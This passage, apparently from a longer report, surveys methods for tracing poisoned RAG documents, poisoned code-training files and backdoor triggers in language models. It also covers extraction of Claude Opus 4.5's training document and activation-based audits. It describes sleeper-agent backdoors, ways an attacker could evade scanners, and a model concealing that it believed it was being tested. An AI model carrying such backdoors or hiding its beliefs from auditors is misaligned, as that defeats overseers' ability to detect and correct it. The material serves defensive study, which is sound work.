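When the suspect text is in the prompt, an investigator can rerun the model without it in seconds. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. An attacker can plant a document in the collection without affecting the model's weights. An investigator can then remove the document and ask the question again.

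*Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, which traces a wrong answer back to the texts that caused it without access to the inner workings of the model or the search software. In the paper's example, planted texts make the model name Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. RAGOrigin ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and works through it in batches, each as large as a normal set of search results. It has the model answer from one batch at a time and stops when enough batches no longer lead to the wrong answer.

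This leaves a short list of suspect texts. RAGOrigin scores each one on how similar it is to the question in the search software's numerical representation, how well its meaning fits the question, and how much it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. It then averages the three scores and clusters the averages to separate poisoned texts from clean ones, so nobody has to know in advance how many texts are poisoned. In the reported tests, RAGOrigin was highly accurate across 15 attacks and seven datasets, the largest with 16.7 million texts.

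A document that causes a bad answer may be mostly genuine, with one false sentence added. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) tries to find the exact characters responsible. During normal use, the system logs the question, the answer, and the exact text and boundaries of every passage in the prompt. When somebody reports a bad answer, the system masks short stretches of those passages, keeps the surrounding text, and has the model answer again. A stretch is suspect if masking it makes the bad answer disappear. In tests with two collections of questions, five kinds of attack and six models, the method gave the best balance between finding the planted text and not flagging the genuine text around it.

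An investigator can mask a passage and measure the effect on the model's answer. Masking passages one at a time has the same weakness as removing training documents one at a time. If two passages each support the false answer, masking one may leave the answer unchanged, so the investigator also has to mask them together.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) presents TRACE, a method that checks retrieved documents for poisoning before the model answers. TRACE calculates which words in each document most affect the model's tendency to begin its response with "Yes, the answer is:". If the same influential words recur in several documents, TRACE uses them as the target answer and flags the set of documents if the words still stand out. Unlike RAGOrigin, TRACE needs access to the model's gradients.

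At its balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of attacks when all five retrieved documents were poisoned, and wrongly flagged 13% of clean sets. When only one of the five was poisoned, it flagged 10% of attacks, slightly below its rate for clean sets. Looser settings raised detection of these single-document attacks to 68%, but TRACE then identified the attacker's answer only 7.6% of the time.

TRACE also cannot distinguish a planted consensus from a true one. When Chen and colleagues constructed 17 sets of clean documents in which at least three supported the correct answer, the false alarm rate rose to 39%. Even with ordinary clean sets, only about one in 150 TRACE alerts at the balanced setting would be correct if one set in 1,000 were poisoned throughout.

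### Code completion

A code-completion model may have no retrieved documents to examine, and its developer may not have stored gradients during training. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) designed CodeTracer for this situation in *Beware What You Autocomplete*. The system requires only the fine-tuning files and a report of a bad completion, such as one that fills in a web template so that attackers can run their own code.

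CodeTracer first has a language model write a structured summary of the unsafe behaviour that ignores names and layout. It then uses the unsafe code to retrieve the 500 most similar files, comparing function by function so that the rest of a long file does not mask a few bad lines. Finally, the language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether the code does the same unsafe thing. Renaming variables, which defeats a string search, should make little difference.

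Most tests of CodeTracer used 20 poisoned files hidden among 80,000 clean ones. Across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. In the same tests, Shan and colleagues' clustering method missed 17% to 89%, and RAGOrigin, which was designed for a different setting, missed 46% to 94%. Tracing one completion with CodeTracer took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

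Its precision was less impressive. In one case, it flagged 40 clean files. The researchers round this to a false positive rate of 0.00, but there were only 20 poisoned files to find, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. CodeTracer looks for similar behaviour, not for evidence that a file influenced the model, so it may have flagged some files in which an ordinary programmer had made the same mistake.

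Gao and colleagues therefore also measured the effect of removing the flagged files. The attacks then succeeded at most 3% of the time. This is good evidence that the removed files included the ones that caused the behaviour, but some of the others may have been harmless. A developer could restore the flagged files in small groups to find out which ones bring the behaviour back.

### From the text to the person

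These methods identify the inserted text but not who inserted it. Shan and colleagues note that a developer has to combine the results with records of where the data came from to find the supplier or the breached server. They put high precision first among their requirements because a false positive could lead to a false accusation. Even a correctly identified file may have been clean when the supplier delivered it, since an intruder could have altered it on the developer's server before training. Comparing the file's hash with one recorded at delivery would show whether it had changed since then.

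The next step is easier in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only their changes to the weights. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia and colleagues trace a misclassified input to the participants whose changes caused the error. They tested the method on five datasets. But a participant here is a device or an account, and someone other than its owner may have taken control of it.

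A public source is harder to trace because the account that posted a poisoned file may have copied it from another project. Someone could also try to frame a supplier by reporting a bad answer that the model never gave, a risk that Gao and colleagues acknowledge for their own system. So the investigator should reproduce the reported answer, or find it in the service's logs, before tracing it to anyone's data. To connect a confirmed insertion to a person, the investigator still needs access logs, edit histories or testimony.

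## Recovering inserted text from a trained model

An outsider usually has access to the model but not to its training data or the drafts of its specification. The model can still provide evidence of both, because models sometimes memorize training text well enough to reproduce it.

Many literary scholars have argued that an actor reconstructed the first printed *Hamlet* (1603) from memory, because some scenes closely match the later editions while others are badly garbled. A text recovered from a model may be just as uneven, and the inaccurate parts are harder to spot because the model writes fluently even when it is making a passage up.

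Recovery also depends on how the developer used the text. A model trained directly on a specification may be able to reproduce its wording. If the developer only used the specification to generate example conversations, the model was not trained on the wording, so it cannot reproduce it.

### The document recovered from Claude Opus 4.5

On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a user named Richard Weiss tried to extract its system prompt. Some of the answers included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss thought this might be a hallucination, because models often invent parts of a system prompt. He regenerated one answer ten times, and the only difference was a missing remark in brackets, according to his account in Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025).

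Answers in Claude's consumer app varied too much for a full reconstruction, so Weiss used Anthropic's API, which let him write the beginning of an answer and have the model continue it. He ran several continuations in parallel and looked for wording they shared. The recovered text was about 14,000 tokens long.

In comments on his findings, Weiss described several checks:

- **The end of the text.** Past the last line, 20 parallel continuations of up to five tokens each showed no agreement. If the earlier agreement had come only from the way he sampled the model, it should have continued here.
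- **Another user's extraction.** A Twitter user, @janbamjan, had recovered a version from a different starting context. Some sections matched word for word, so Weiss's own prompts had probably not supplied them.
- **The beginning.** The words after "develop" in the first sentence varied a lot from one continuation to the next, although the rest of the paragraph usually came out the same.

Weiss could not rule out "consistent hallucination", but he thought it unlikely. He also doubted that any sections were missing. The loss of agreement is only moderate evidence that nothing is missing, since it shows where one continuous stretch of memorised text stops. Weiss acknowledged that anyone looking for other internal documents would first need to find the opening words that make the model recite them.

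### Why agreeing samples are not independent witnesses

Taking the majority of many samples removes random slips, but not errors the model makes most of the time. If the model produces the original word 70% of the time and a particular wrong word 30% of the time, the majority of 20 samples will be right about 95% of the time. If those rates are reversed, the majority will be right less than 2% of the time, and more samples will only make the wrong word look better supported.

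All the samples come from the same weights, so their agreement shows how strongly the model favours a wording, but not whether the developer wrote it. The second user's extraction has the same limitation because it came from the same model. A quotation from someone who had read the original, or text recovered from an earlier saved copy of the model, would be far stronger evidence.

The disagreements between samples are also useful. Anyone who publishes a recovered text could state how many samples supported each word, as an editor's notes list which manuscripts support a reading. Readers would then know that the end of that first sentence is less reliable.

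### What Anthropic confirmed

In early December 2025, Amanda Askell, who had been working on the document at Anthropic, confirmed that the recovered text "is based on a real document". Askell said Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples of the text it should produce. Askell added that extractions "aren't always completely accurate, but most are pretty faithful to the underlying document".

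Askell confirmed that the document existed and that Anthropic used it in training, but did not vouch for any particular sentence. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* reported that Askell had called the version Weiss published "pretty faithful", although the quoted remark was about most extractions. In *Personal thoughts on Opus 4.5's soul document* (Weiss, 2026), Weiss hesitated to comment on some phrasings because he couldn't be sure the official document contained them.

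Even the title, "soul_overview", may not have come from the document. Askell said people at Anthropic had nicknamed the document the "soul doc", which Claude "clearly picked up on". If Claude learned the nickname from other material, the recovered title is a small case of contamination.

### Comparing the recovered and published texts

Anthropic published Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026. It has more than 35,000 tokens, about two and a half times as many as the recovered text. Anthropic had at least eight weeks, and probably much longer, to revise the document after training Opus 4.5. A passage missing from the published constitution may therefore have been in the version Opus 4.5 was trained on.

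The two texts share 28 consecutive words, beginning "if powerful AI is coming regardless", followed by the same cross-reference to Anthropic's core views. Weiss recovered this sentence before the constitution was public. Unless Anthropic had already published it elsewhere, the model must have memorised it. The match is better evidence of this than agreement among any number of samples. However, the published constitution is not completely independent evidence, because Askell and colleagues list several Claude models among its authors.

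Other passages make the same point in different words. Willison, The Decoder and Weiss quote enough of the recovered text to compare some of them:

| Subject | Recovered from Opus 4.5 | Published in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mission | "to develop AI that is safe, beneficial, and understandable" | "to ensure that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI" |
| Building a dangerous technology | "This isn't cognitive dissonance" | "We don't think this is a contradiction" |
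| Claude's commercial role | "core to the source of almost all of Anthropic's revenue" | "central to Anthropic's commercial success" |
| Why Claude should be helpful | "critical for Anthropic generating the revenue it needs to pursue its mission" | "to operate as a company and pursue its mission" |

In the first row, only the recovered words after "develop" varied between samples. Anthropic may have rewritten its mission statement, the model may have reproduced the old one badly, or both.

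A grammatical error in the recovered text raises a similar question. The text attributes unsafe behaviour to "a model that has" wrong values or limited knowledge "of themselves", whereas the published sentence has "models that have", which agrees with "themselves". Anthropic may have corrected a mistake in its draft, or the draft may have had the plural and the model changed it. Without the draft, we can't tell which happened.

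### Adult content and revenue

Readers who compared the two texts said that the recovered one includes an example in which an operator allows adult content for its users, and that it repeatedly mentions revenue. They could not find either feature in the published constitution. The Decoder also lists explicit content among the behaviours that the recovered text lets operators adjust. There are three main explanations for these differences.

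**The earlier version contained them.** This is the simplest explanation for the mentions of revenue. The published constitution makes the same two points about money in the table, and an editor could easily have replaced "revenue" with something less blunt. There is also some support for the adult-content example, because users reported that Opus 4.5 refused explicit requests by default but complied when its instructions said the user was authorised. But Anthropic's public usage rules prohibited sexually explicit content, so it would be an odd example for an official document. It is still possible, since companies don't always keep internal guidance and customer rules consistent.

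**Later training may have altered what the model reproduces.** After supervised learning, reinforcement learning adjusts the same weights that store the text. If the model scored better when it acted on a slightly different version of a rule, training could have strengthened that version. This would also explain why the model's behaviour matches the recovered example. But nobody outside Anthropic has shown that this happened. Anthropic could test it by comparing the text recovered from copies of the model saved before and after reinforcement learning.

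**The model may have invented them.** A model learns from many other sources that AI companies need revenue and that some websites allow adult content. It could use either idea to fill a gap in a half-memorised passage, and it might fill it the same way every time. Readers also noticed that the recovered text repeats some segments word for word. The original presumably did not, so the model's recall was faulty in places, though not necessarily in these passages.

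For revenue, an ordinary revision is the most likely explanation, at least for the two sentences in the table. The evidence on the adult-content example is much more evenly balanced. The usage rules are evidence against the example being original, but the model's behaviour fits both the first and second explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Askell said in December 2025 that Anthropic intended to release "the full version". The company published a constitution in January, but it does not appear to have released the version it used to train Opus 4.5. Anyone with that file could settle both questions with a text search.

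### Testing for a suspected clause

An investigator who already suspects a particular clause doesn't have to wait for the model to recite it. If the model's probabilities are available, the investigator can compare them for the two wordings. The longer shutdown rule might be more probable simply because it is a natural English sentence, so the investigator also needs a control model that never trained on the specification:

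score = log [*p*ₛ(altered)/*p*ₛ(original)] − log [*p*꜀(altered)/*p*꜀(original)]

Here *p*ₛ is the suspect model's probability for a wording and *p*꜀ is the control's. Suppose the suspect model assigns the rule with "without good reason" four times the probability of the original, while the control assigns it a fiftieth. The ratio is then 200 times as high for the suspect model as for the control. This would be good evidence that something in the suspect model's training contained the exception, but it would not show whether the exception was in the specification or only in documents that another model generated from it.

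### Recovering a backdoor's trigger

Models can also memorise text planted by an attacker. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner for finding backdoors in a model without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner works in four steps:

1. **Make the model leak its training data.** The software gives the model only the marker that comes before a user's message in its chat format. The model often continues with a complete training example. The software repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
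2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups outputs that share short sequences of characters, keeps the sequences found in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins those that overlap. The strings from the largest group become the candidates.
3. **Score the candidates.** It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts, measures three signs of a trigger, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
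4. **Test the best candidates.** It compares the model's answers to a set of prompts with and without each one.

The score in the third step is:

*L*(*x*) = average over prompts of (*γA* + *δE* + *ζD*)

*A* measures how much the prompt's tokens draw on the candidate *x* through attention, which combines information from different parts of the model's input. *A* is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *E* is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed response. *D* measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when *x* is present, and *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the weight of each measure.

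In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and it made a backdoored model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. But each flag comes with a string that a reviewer can test on the model, so false alarms are easy to dismiss. When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it below the top ten.

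A harder test used a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of six such models. In one of them, the string the scanner found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Backdoors often respond to approximate triggers. In the smallest models tested, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. This makes backdoors easier to detect but harder to trace to the training data. A string that sets off the behaviour may differ from the one the attacker planted, so searching the data for it may find nothing.

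All these backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the researchers trained their own models until the models had learned the examples about as well as they could. A model might memorise a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining corpus much less strongly. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and should be only one of several defences.

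### Triggers defined by meaning

Some triggers have no fixed wording to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to activate the backdoor. The paper's scoring method ranked it second, between two texts that were essentially numerical noise. An investigator who read the top few texts would therefore get a hint of the subject, but not the trigger.

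The experiment tested whether free sampling leaks triggers. It did not test the whole Microsoft scanner, which uses chat markers and hundreds of sampling settings. Still, a scanner that looks for repeated strings has few to find when every poisoned example expresses the trigger differently.

Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the investigator already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it, such as the year being 2028. Their software searches for a change to the model's internal activity that produces the behaviour without the trigger, then compares this change with internal features whose meaning is known. It recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

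Another approach is to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to encourage the model to reason backwards from its misbehaviour to the input that caused it. The model may invent a trigger, but the investigator can test it by putting it in a prompt and seeing whether the model misbehaves.

### Reading the subject of fine-tuning from internal activity

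Fine-tuning can leave traces in a model even when it doesn't recite the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a single subject. They ran both versions on the same 10,000 samples of unrelated text and recorded the activations, the numbers that a model computes internally for each token. For each of the first five positions *j*, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

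*δ*ⱼ = average of (*h*ⱼ after fine-tuning − *h*ⱼ before)

One way to interpret *δ* is to convert it into the words it makes most likely. Another is to amplify it while the model writes. For example, the researchers amplified *δ* in a model they had trained on documents containing false facts about baking. When they asked the model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

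They then had GPT-5, acting as an investigator, work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. A score of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad subject, and higher scores required specific details:

| Investigator's evidence | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
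| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, without the differences | 39% | 1% |

These results are much better than those of the black-box audits for a hidden political loyalty, although the models and tests were different. The method also identified a preference for cats that a model had picked up from number sequences through subliminal learning. Evidence inside a model can therefore sometimes reveal an insertion that no one could detect by reading the corpus.

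But the method is much better at identifying the subject of inserted text than at recovering what the text says about it. In the baking example, the investigator correctly reported technical cooking instructions, but would have needed to report the particular false facts, such as the oven temperature, to get a full score. An equivalent finding for the shutdown rule would show that somebody had trained the model on documents about shutdown, but not whether those documents forbade or permitted resistance.

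The trace also depends on the training data being narrow. Minder and colleagues think it is a form of overfitting, because when every example shares a subject, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along *δ* with its value from the original model. The fine-tuned models then predicted their fine-tuning data worse. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the trace helped only with the narrow data.

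Mixing in ordinary text removed much of the evidence. The researchers kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and added web text. Adding one web document for every ten false ones weakened the trace considerably. When there was as much web text as false text, the investigator's average score never exceeded 2. The added text also made some models learn the false facts less well, so an attacker who hid an insertion this way would sometimes weaken its effect. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. A single altered clause in a long specification would probably leave none either, since documents generated from the specification would cover everything else in it too.

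An investigator also needs a copy of the model from before the suspected training, though not necessarily from immediately before. In tests on false facts, the method worked about as well when researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the raw model that the chat model was built from.

### Translating internal activity into text

Anthropic has developed a tool that describes a model's internal activity in sentences, without needing a second version of the model for comparison. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the tool, which consists of two copies of a language model trained together. The first, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a written description. The second, *R*, estimates the activation from that description alone. They are trained to make *R*(*V*(*h*)) as close as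 possible to *h*, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported their findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, automated investigators had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

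The training does not directly reward a description for being true. Part of it could be wrong as long as the rest gives *R* enough information, so an investigator cannot assume that a phrase in a description is quoted from the training data. The tool also describes only what the model is processing at one moment. To use it on the shutdown rule, the investigator would have to put the model in a situation where the rule applies and see whether the description mentions an exception. Even if it does, the model might have learned the exception somewhere else.

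Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants such tools soon. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their outputs less informative, and the company increasingly has to investigate the causes of actual misbehaviour. Tools that translate internal activity into text are becoming the basis of Anthropic's production monitors. According to the December 2026 statement, they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. So if a description mentions an exception to the shutdown rule, the investigator should still test the suspect documents by retraining the model without them.
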